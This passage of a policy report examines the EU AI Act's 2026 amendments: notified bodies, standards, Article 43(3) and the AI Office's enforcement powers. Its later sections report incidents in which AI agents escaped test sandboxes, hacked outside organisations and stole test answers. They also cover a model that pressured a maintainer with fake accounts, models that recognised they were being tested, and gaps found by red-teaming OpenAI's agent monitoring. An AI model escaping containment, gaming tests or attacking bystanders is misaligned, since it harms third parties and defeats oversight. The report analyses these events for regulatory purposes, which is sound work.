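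CEN and CENELEC had published the quality management standard, EN 18286, by late July, according to their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). But a new standard gives no presumption of conformity until the European Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal. The citation followed in October. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

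BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) says the standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The standard can help the maker of the CV-ranking tool organise its testing and decide who is responsible for it. The standards that are still missing would need to cover how to test for age bias and how much bias is acceptable.

EN 18286 also does not let biometric providers avoid a notified body. Article 43 requires standards or common specifications on the technical requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, before they can do so. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021 that the Act might never need its own notified bodies, even for biometrics, because the Commission hoped to have standards ready before the rules applied. The delay to the standards has so far had the opposite effect, because more biometric providers will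 need a notified body the longer it lasts.

There may be few notified bodies to choose from, because national arrangements for conformity assessment were also late. Article 35 requires the Commission to keep a public list of these bodies up to date (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 35 AI Act Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies*). Any count of designated bodies should come from that list, which is in the Commission's NANDO database.

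Lawmakers gave providers of Annex III systems 16 more months and providers of Annex I products another year. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are unfinished. Under the recitals, the Commission is to have standards and guidance in place "in due time", but the regulation does not provide for a further delay if they are late.

### How assessors qualify

#### One application

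Many of the organisations likely to assess AI systems already certify products such as medical devices. Under the amended Article 28, an organisation can apply for designation under a product law and the AI Act together, and the authorities assess it once. Existing notified bodies can use the same procedure and reuse documents from their earlier designations. The authority that approved them for products also handles their AI Act application unless the member state chooses another.

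The single application is available only if the product law provides for one. The European Parliament and Council give the two medical device regulations as examples. Even without a single application, a body designated under several product laws needs only one designation under the AI Act, which covers its work under all of them.

#### Codes for what an assessor knows

The new Annex XIV contains 22 codes, which authorities use to define what each notified body may assess, since a single designation could be too broad. For example, a laboratory qualified to assess the sensors in a lift may lack the expertise to assess software that reads X-rays.

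| Group | What the codes describe | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIP (11 codes) | The product law that covers the AI system | Lifts, toys, medical devices |
| AIB (3 codes) | The type of biometric system | Remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition |
| AIH (8 codes) | The technology inside the system | Machine learning on images, generative AI, AI agents |

Authorities can combine the codes. An assessor of the stadium's face recognition software might need one code for remote identification and another for machine learning on images and video.

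Some technology codes are broader than others. Conventional machine learning has five, mostly divided by the kind of data, while generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models share one. A notified body that has worked only with chatbots could therefore have the same technology code as one that specialises in generated video. AI agents fall under a code for emerging technologies that no other code covers, although an agent built on a language model also seems to fit the generative AI code.

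No code covers recruitment, education or the other Annex III areas that use internal control. The Commission can change the list of codes through a delegated act. If it decided to require outside assessment of the CV-ranking tool, it would probably have to add a code as well, and authorities would then need time to approve assessors.

#### Interim powers until 2028

The European Parliament and Council tried to avoid a shortage of assessors like the one that followed the stricter medical device rules. Notified bodies that already work under a product law in Section A of Annex I may assess the AI in those products before being designated under the AI Act. Their notifying authority must already have checked that they meet the Act's main requirements for independence and competence, and they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

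The recitals and the article leave some doubt about when the interim power ends. Recital 18 describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it in January 2028. But the rules for Annex I products do not apply until August 2028. If the power ends in January, it will expire six months before any manufacturer needs it and will help only companies that want an early assessment.

The article sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. A notified body that applied on time could therefore argue that it may keep working while awaiting a decision. This reading makes the provision more useful, and a recital cannot override an article. Without this reading, authorities would have about six months to process the last applications before manufacturers needed certificates.

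### What the new Article 43(3) requires assessors to examine

For AI in regulated products, the original Article 43(3) relied on the assessment procedure in each product law. Jacobs and colleagues found that this could leave the manufacturer's quality system unexamined.

Suppose the boiler company adds a machine learning component that shuts off the gas when it detects a dangerous flame. A notified body examines the design under module B and the finished boilers under module F. Under the 2024 text, it would also have examined the component's technical documentation, and could have asked for training data or further tests. But it would not have had to audit the company's quality system, because neither module includes such an audit. So nobody outside the company might have checked how it decides that a software update is safe, or how it handles customers' reports of false alarms.

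In November 2025, the Commission proposed a solution that created the reverse problem. It added an assessment of the quality system but deleted the sentence requiring examination of the AI system's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that some products go through module H, which relies on quality assurance alone, and argued that assessors needed to examine both the quality system and the technical documentation. Under the proposal, a boat manufacturer using module H could have had its procedures approved without a notified body ever testing or inspecting the AI that helps steer the boat.

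The final text requires both.

| | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Amended Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the provider's quality system assessed? | Only if the product law requires it | Yes | Yes |
| Is the AI system itself examined? | Yes | Not if the product law relies on quality assurance alone | Yes |

The amended article applies the parts of Annex VII on quality-system assessment, access to data and models, further tests, and retraining. It also applies the part on surveillance after approval, so the boiler company's notified body must return periodically to check that staff follow the approved procedures.

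Manufacturers can add the AI procedures to the quality system they already use for their products, so they do not need a second one. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises can also meet some of the requirements in a simplified way, an option previously limited to microenterprises.

Oddly, after the change, a notified body will regularly audit how the boiler company handles problems with its flame detector, but no outsider will routinely check how the maker of the CV-ranking tool, which falls under Annex III, handles complaints of age discrimination. The amendments did not change internal control under Annex VI.

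#### Products that fall outside

Lawmakers also reduced the number of products that need this assessment. AI used only for convenience, performance or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, an AI component that saves fuel in a boiler would normally be exempt, unless its failure could cause a gas leak. A product's AI also no longer counts as high-risk just because the product needs an outside assessment for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as its use of radio frequencies.

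By August 2027 the Commission must also identify where a product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the AI Act's requirements for those products, provided that overall protection does not fall. Until it does, manufacturers and assessors cannot know exactly what some assessments will cover.

The amendments did not close the gap that Jacobs and colleagues found for custom-made medical devices.

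#### Machinery's move to its own law

The European Parliament and Council removed machinery almost entirely from this system by moving it from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already covered vehicles. They wanted to prevent overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, which has its own rules on some machine learning components.

The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on quality management and monitoring after sale. These AI requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a consistent level of protection. Until the Commission cites AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to gain a presumption of conformity.

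This could weaken the checks while keeping the substance of the rules. The new Article 43(3) covers only Section A, so its compulsory assessment of the quality system does not apply to machines. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, but the amendments do not require it to change that regulation's assessment procedures. If a manufacturer can choose a procedure without a quality audit, the gap that Jacobs and colleagues found in the 2024 text could reappear for industrial robots.

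### When a manufacturer can still avoid a notified body

Under the amended Article 43(3), manufacturers that may assess their own products by following harmonised standards may still do so, but only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's technical requirements.

Suppose a boat manufacturer follows every relevant boat standard, and the law would normally let it assess its own boat. It then adds an AI component that helps avoid collisions. If AI standards cover accuracy, data quality, human oversight and the other requirements, and the manufacturer applies them all, it can still do the whole assessment itself. If it does not apply one of them, it needs a notified body. At present it would need one anyway, because those AI standards do not exist.

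A sentence that lawmakers added in 2026 complicates this by providing that manufacturers need not choose outside assessment "only because the product includes" high-risk AI, if product law does not require it. The more convincing interpretation is that the AI component makes it harder to qualify for self-assessment but does not remove the option. The boat manufacturer might argue instead that boat law does not require a notified body, so the missing AI standards should not force it to use one. But this would make the condition in the sentences before the added one pointless, and the recitals also refer to manufacturers relying on standards to comply with both laws.

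This option could become more common once the standards are available. The amendments require the Commission to request further standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product law together. These would reduce duplicated work, but the request gives the standards bodies another task before they have finished the first set.

### The AI Office's role in assessing systems before sale

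#### Article 75(1e)

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole supervision of many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Article 75(1e) makes the Office responsible for assessing such systems before sale if they are high-risk and need third-party assessment.

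The Commission "shall entrust" the tests or assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, so the Office will not usually do the work itself. The Commission can withdraw a task immediately if a notified body performs badly. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly.

Few systems are likely to qualify. The Office's supervision of systems built on a provider's own model does not cover Annex I products, and within Annex III only biometric systems can require a notified body. The rule will therefore mainly apply to biometric systems that a model developer builds on its own model or that form part of a large platform. Once standards are available, some of these providers can choose internal control instead.

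For the systems that remain, the Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body, which seems to remove the manufacturer's usual choice of assessor. This resembles the Gujarat experiment, where auditors were assigned, and should make it harder to shop for a lenient assessor. But the amendments do not explain how the Commission will choose or whether the provider can suggest a candidate. The company also still pays the assessor directly, which leaves some financial connection between them, whereas auditors in Gujarat were paid from a central fund.

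#### A biometric tool built on the developer's own model

Suppose a large developer trains a general-purpose model that handles text, images and speech. Training takes more than 10^25 operations, so the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer then uses the model to build a tool that infers from callers' voices whether they are angry, and offers it to airlines for their customer service lines.

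The tool is a high-risk biometric system because it recognises emotions. If the developer first sells it after 2 December 2027 and the necessary standards are still missing, the tool needs a third-party assessment. Because the developer made both the model and the tool, it applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body. That body would probably need the codes for emotion recognition and generative AI.

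The notified body audits the developer's quality system and examines the tool's technical documentation. It might find that the developer tested the tool on few callers with strong regional accents, and run its own test to see whether the tool mistakes their speech for anger. If the tool passes, the developer receives a certificate and can add the CE marking.

The model itself does not go through this procedure. Its developer evaluates it under Article 55 and reports to the AI Office. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice must normally hire outside evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk the developer has identified. These evaluators do not issue a certificate.

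The notified body can ask for access to the trained model if it has exhausted other ways of judging the tool. It would use that access to find out, for example, why the tool misjudges certain accents. The assessment does not cover whether the same model can help someone attack a power grid. The CE marking an airline sees on the tool is therefore not evidence that anyone has approved the underlying model.

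The two procedures also stay separate when the developer releases a new version of the model. The notified body decides whether the tool needs another assessment, and the developer judges whether the model's systemic risks have changed.

Nannini and colleagues describe a similar division when the model and the system come from different companies. If a start-up built the anger-detection tool on the developer's model, the start-up would be responsible for the tool and the developer for the model. The start-up would choose its own notified body, and a national authority would normally supervise the tool.

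Assessing the start-up's tool could be harder because the start-up may not have the model's parameters or training data. The Act requires a written agreement between the start-up and the model's supplier on the information and technical access the start-up needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule, which gives the start-up more leverage. However, a notified body may still not see everything it would see if one company had built both the model and the tool.

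### Whether the changes were justified

The European Parliament and Council argue that the amendments make the law workable without reducing protection. They say companies faced duplicated procedures and rising costs while the standards and authorities they needed were late. They also say the single application will speed up the approval of assessors with "the same level of scrutiny", and the additional time will help avoid different interpretations across the EU.

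The argument for postponing the original date is strongest for biometric systems. Without standards or common specifications, a provider that sells to private customers must use a notified body, and if no qualified body exists, it cannot lawfully sell a new system. The interim power for product assessors does not solve this, because it covers only regulated products. The original date could therefore have kept new biometric products off the market through no fault of their providers.

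The argument for delay is weaker for systems under internal control. The maker of the CV-ranking tool needs no notified body, standards are voluntary, and the Act's requirements have been public since 2024. The company could have designed its own tests, although this would have cost more and national authorities might have disagreed about whether the tests were good enough. These problems would justify some leniency in the first year, but it is less clear that they justified a 16-month delay for every area of Annex III.

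The delay will also have effects after it ends, because the later date lets more systems qualify for the exemption for products already on the market. Companies have a reason to launch products before December 2027 and then avoid major changes, even when a redesign would make the products safer.

Before lawmakers agreed the final text, Jacobs and colleagues wrote that the Act seemed to put avoiding extra burdens ahead of addressing AI's risks. The new Article 43(3) meets their objection for most regulated products. The removal of machinery and the narrower definition of a safety component give critics new reasons to make the same complaint. However, neither change necessarily makes a product less safe if the product laws are strict enough.

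More time will not help every provider. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace. These agents need better engineering or closer monitoring, and a finished standard may only make the problem more obvious.

The standards have also drawn criticism. The contents of drafts are confidential until they enter public enquiry, so outsiders have had little chance to examine most of them. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Companies that fully apply the standards can often avoid a notified body, so the people who write the standards help decide what a safe system is and how often an independent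 body checks one.

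## Enforcement and outside testing since August 2026

No notified body checks a general-purpose model before release, so the EU relies on the AI Office to find problems and make providers correct them. The Office has had the legal powers to do this since 2 August 2026. Over that summer, AI agents at leading developers broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, so the Office soon had difficult cases to consider.

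### What the AI Office can do without a certificate

A notified body reads a provider's documents, runs tests if they leave doubts, and grants or refuses a certificate. Four articles of the AI Act let the Commission, mostly through the AI Office, do comparable work on general-purpose models.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Closest equivalent in a notified body's work |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | When it needs them to assess compliance | Reading the technical documentation |
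| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Testing the system |
| Request measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate, with an extra condition for measures against systemic risk | Refusing a certificate or attaching conditions |
| Impose fines (Article 101) | When a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or fails to cooperate | None |

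The two arrangements differ most when the assessor has doubts or has no time to look. A biometric system that needs a certificate stays off the market until the notified body is satisfied, so a delay costs the provider money. A general-purpose model can go on the market without waiting for the AI Office and normally stays on the market until the Commission acts, so a delay leaves the public exposed to any risk the model poses.

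#### Looking inside the model

The Office usually starts by requesting documents and information under Article 91, which covers the documents that providers must already keep and anything else needed to assess compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission recruited 60 independent experts for this panel, including Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code of Practice's safety chapter.

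Under the *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, issued in July 2026, the Commission's officials or experts may ask for a general-purpose model's weights (its parameters), source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. A notified body, by contrast, must exhaust all other reasonable means before it can see a trained model.

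If the AI Office doubted a company's claim that its model could not help criminals attack a hospital's network, its experts could run the model for days with hacking tools and inspect its internal state as it worked. The Commission could also make the company switch off any logging of these tests, so the company could not later tune the model to pass them.

The Commission chooses these experts through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or by public procurement. The provider may object that an expert lacks independence or competence, but it cannot pick a replacement. This removes the incentive that led auditors in Gujarat to please the factories that hired them.

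Finding independent experts may be harder. When the European Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. The organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models often have such contracts, and the Code of Practice encourages more of them by requiring signatories to hire outside evaluators. Applying the rule strictly would leave the Commission with few experienced testers, though the rule does not automatically exclude these organisations.

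#### Making the provider act

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If officials read a worrying Model Report but never evaluate the model, they may be able to fine the provider for breaking its duties, but they could struggle to demand a particular safeguard. The provider can avoid a formal demand by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

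Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for breaking the main rules, withholding information or refusing access to a model. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It considers commitments under the Code of Practice when setting the amount.

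The July regulation gives the Commission an emergency power that comes closest to refusing a certificate. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the Commission initially finds that a provider has broken the Act, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Knowing when to use this power is difficult because signatories of the Code need not submit their Model Report until release, and sometimes may send the full version three weeks later. A warning in time to stop a release would often have to come from someone other than the provider.

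The AI Office has tried to create other sources of information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on models. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

The AI Office's capacity is still limited. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The safety staff have to read reports from every provider of a model with systemic risk, follow new research and prepare any legal case.

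### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent providers a document titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

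Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises press reports on the questions. The Commission asked selected developers how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by other AI systems, and how they monitor people's use of a model after release. It also asked what access they gave outside evaluators and what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations.

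The questions about evaluators address a weakness in the Code, which lets each company choose its testers and decide how much to act on their findings. Official questions give a company a reason to record why it ignored a recommendation. However, the answers come from the company, so officials would also have to ask the evaluators whether they considered their access adequate.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said it had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some of them. The Commission separately sent questions about copyright to more than 30 AI companies.

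The Office started sooner than many of the national authorities that will supervise high-risk systems. Member states had to name a single point of contact for the Act by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 Marcelin found that the Commission's list included contacts for only eight of the 27. The national authorities may be the first outsiders to examine the CV-ranking tool, but they have until December 2027 to prepare.

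### The agents that left their test environments

OpenAI disclosed the best-known incident in July 2026. Two of its models, including its flagship Sol, were taking a test in a restricted environment. According to The Next Web, they reached the internet by using a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. They then broke into Hugging Face's production systems to steal the hidden answers to the test.

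Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, writes that technical details presented in August showed many copies of the models sharing ways to break in, rather than one rogue agent. He doubts that reading models' written reasoning offers much practical protection, because an analyst studying one record may spot the plan easily, but a company has to flag it while millions of records accumulate.

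Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September, Google reported a similar case, described in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model found information online, guessed passwords and entered the systems of three companies, which it treated as part of the exercise.

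The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Both companies voluntarily gave it documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes a speech by Virkkunen the same day, in which she said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

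The August requests covered the same subjects, so press accounts of the two rounds may partly describe the same letters. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The panel held a special meeting that day on incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

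On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. Officials wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), Stanciuc quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, therefore, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company over the incidents or found that either had broken the law.

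### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

Some lawyers think the Commission has no case because Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before a provider places them on the market or puts them into service. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains a similar exception. On this reading, a company testing an unreleased model would have no duties under the Act for that test, even if the model attacked someone.

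Küsters considers the OpenAI incident the most consequential AI security incident so far, but he thinks the exemption probably puts it outside the Act's reporting rules. Those rules would require a signatory of the Code to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Where they don't apply, the AI Office depends on companies to volunteer the information.

The exemption has a sensible purpose, because developers have to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous, and they might test less if every alarming result risked a fine. But a law can protect developers who discover that their model can hack and still hold them responsible for controlling the test poorly.

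People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. Providers must also sometimes notify the Commission of a model before its training ends, so at least some duties begin before release. A company could argue that Article 55 requires it to consider development risks only by the time it sells the model.

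The companies' position is weaker if they were already using the models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, similarly argues that the rules can apply once a company releases an AI system to its own staff. The Commission also reads "placing on the market" broadly enough to cover some internal use. For example, a developer whose engineers rely on a new model to maintain its public chatbot could not easily call that model a prototype.

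As written, the exemption would not cover a model already on sale in the EU at the time of the test. The outcome could therefore depend on whether each model was on sale there on the day of the breach.

Another argument relies on Article 2(8), which excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. A test that ends on another company's servers has reached the real world, but an accidental escape fits the Act's definition of such testing poorly. The Act defines it as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, with the aim of gathering data.

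Other laws apply even if the research is exempt from the Act. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu states that research should comply with applicable EU law, and AI developers have no special permission to enter other people's computers. The breaches could also be evidence about models already on sale. If a company uses the same security team and similar barriers for its research models and its released ones, the AI Office can reasonably ask whether the released models are secure.

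The Commission's argument is strongest for a model that was on sale or in regular internal use, and much weaker for one that nobody had used outside the test. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide how far the exemption goes.

### Whether a certificate would have helped

A certificate for the finished model would probably not have prevented these breaches. A notified body examines a system when its provider wants to sell it, but the models attacked other organisations while their developers were still testing them. The assessment might also have missed this danger, because an assessor checking whether a model is safe for customers has no particular reason to check whether testing it could harm bystanders.

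An audit of the company would have had a better chance of catching the problem. An auditor with the powers that Annex VII gives notified bodies, including site visits, could have asked what separated the test machines from the internet and who would notice if a model reached it.

That would have required clear rules on containing models during tests, which the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not include. OpenAI's models used a flaw that nobody had reported, so an auditor who checked every known weakness might still have approved the test environment. The auditor would also have had to check how quickly staff could detect and stop an escape. The research exemption could have caused the same dispute about a notified body's authority that it now causes about the AI Office's.

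The Office can at least ask questions after an incident without waiting for the next product or scheduled audit. So far this has led to letters and replies. Both companies had already made the breaches public, so the evidence that started the inquiry came from the developers.

### How developers have used outside evaluators

Developers send their full Model Reports only to the AI Office, so most public evidence about outside testing comes from the reports they publish with new models, called system cards, and from what evaluators publish. Some of the largest developers were already using outside evaluators when the duties for models began to apply in August 2025.

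OpenAI released GPT-5 that month. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR tested whether the model could automate AI research, survive on its own outside OpenAI's control or sabotage OpenAI. OpenAI gave METR early versions of the model, its reasoning traces and background information. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk in any of these ways. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication, because METR had seen sensitive information. The approval requirement may have been a fair exchange for better access, but it gave OpenAI some control over what the public learned.

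Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 in November 2025 and obtained assessments from Apollo Research and the security companies Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google named the testers in its announcement but gave readers little basis for judging how thorough their testing was.

Outside testing can end without a conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that Apollo Research received an early version of the model less than two weeks before its release in February 2026. Apollo found no glaring problems, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Apollo decided that it could not learn much without substantially more experiments, and it gave no formal assessment.

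Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, and a notified body paid to issue a certificate might have felt more pressure to reach a verdict. But the model still went on sale. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and Apollo had about half that. The Commission could not yet impose fines.

These examples show that outside testing before release is practical for leading developers. It is unclear how often this testing changes a decision to release, because the developer writes the system card and chooses which findings to mention. The Commission's questions about evaluators' access and recommendations could help officials find out, but the answers would not automatically be public.

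### Two outside reviews in 2026

#### The UK AI Security Institute and Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, after giving it internet access and turning off its safeguards against cyberattacks. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

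It published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), in October. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, though it frequently called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but more of them said they were being tested.

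These results show a weakness in self-assessment that relies on easily gathered evidence. If a provider had documented only the model's answers to questions about right and wrong, its file would have looked reassuring, because the problem appeared only when someone put the model in a realistic situation and watched what it did. Newer models behaved better, but this may be partly because they recognised the test.

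In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic, the model's developer, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This suggests that a company can be frank about its own model, at least when an outside body already knows what happened.

This one test shows that outside evaluators can cause the same kind of accident as developers, so evaluators who receive models with few safeguards under the Code also need secure test environments. It does not show how often the model would attack strangers in ordinary use, when its safeguards are on, or that Anthropic's own staff would have missed the behaviour.

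#### METR and OpenAI's internal monitoring

METR's review focused more on OpenAI than on the model. A researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, and OpenAI gave them deep access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published on 22 October 2026, reports several gaps in what the system covered and could detect.

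OpenAI responded in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and every run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards. This suggests that three weeks of outside work can help improve a developer's controls. The outsiders knew OpenAI's systems far less well than OpenAI did, but they were trying to defeat them.

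One review cannot show whether OpenAI would have closed the gaps by itself, or how its monitoring compares with other companies'. Developers that allow outside reviews may also be more careful than those that refuse them. The review described the system as of 21 July, so parts of the review were out of date when it was published.

EU law required neither review, and OpenAI agreed to METR's visit voluntarily. The outside evaluations that the Code requires cover the model's systemic risks and would not necessarily have included a company's system for monitoring its own agents.

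The AI Office may be able to order something similar. The July regulation allows it to request the same access an employee has, including to the infrastructure that runs a model, which would be enough to repeat much of METR's work. A company might object that Article 92 covers evaluating a model, not the company's internal monitoring. The Office could answer that Article 55 requires adequate security and control of systemic risks, and that it cannot judge either without checking whether the monitoring works.
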